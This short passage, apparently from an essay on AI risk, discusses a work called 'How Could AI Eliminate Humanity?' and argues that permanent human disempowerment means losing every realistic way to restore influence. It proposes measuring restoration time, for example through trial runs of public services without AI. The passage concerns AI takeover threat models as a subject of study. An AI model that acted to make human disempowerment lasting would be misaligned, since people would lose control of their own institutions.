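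*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a more useful distinction between having little influence and being unable to regain it. Disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. An index of disempowerment would therefore also need to measure how long restoration would take. Trial runs without AI could give a rough estimate for one public service at a time.
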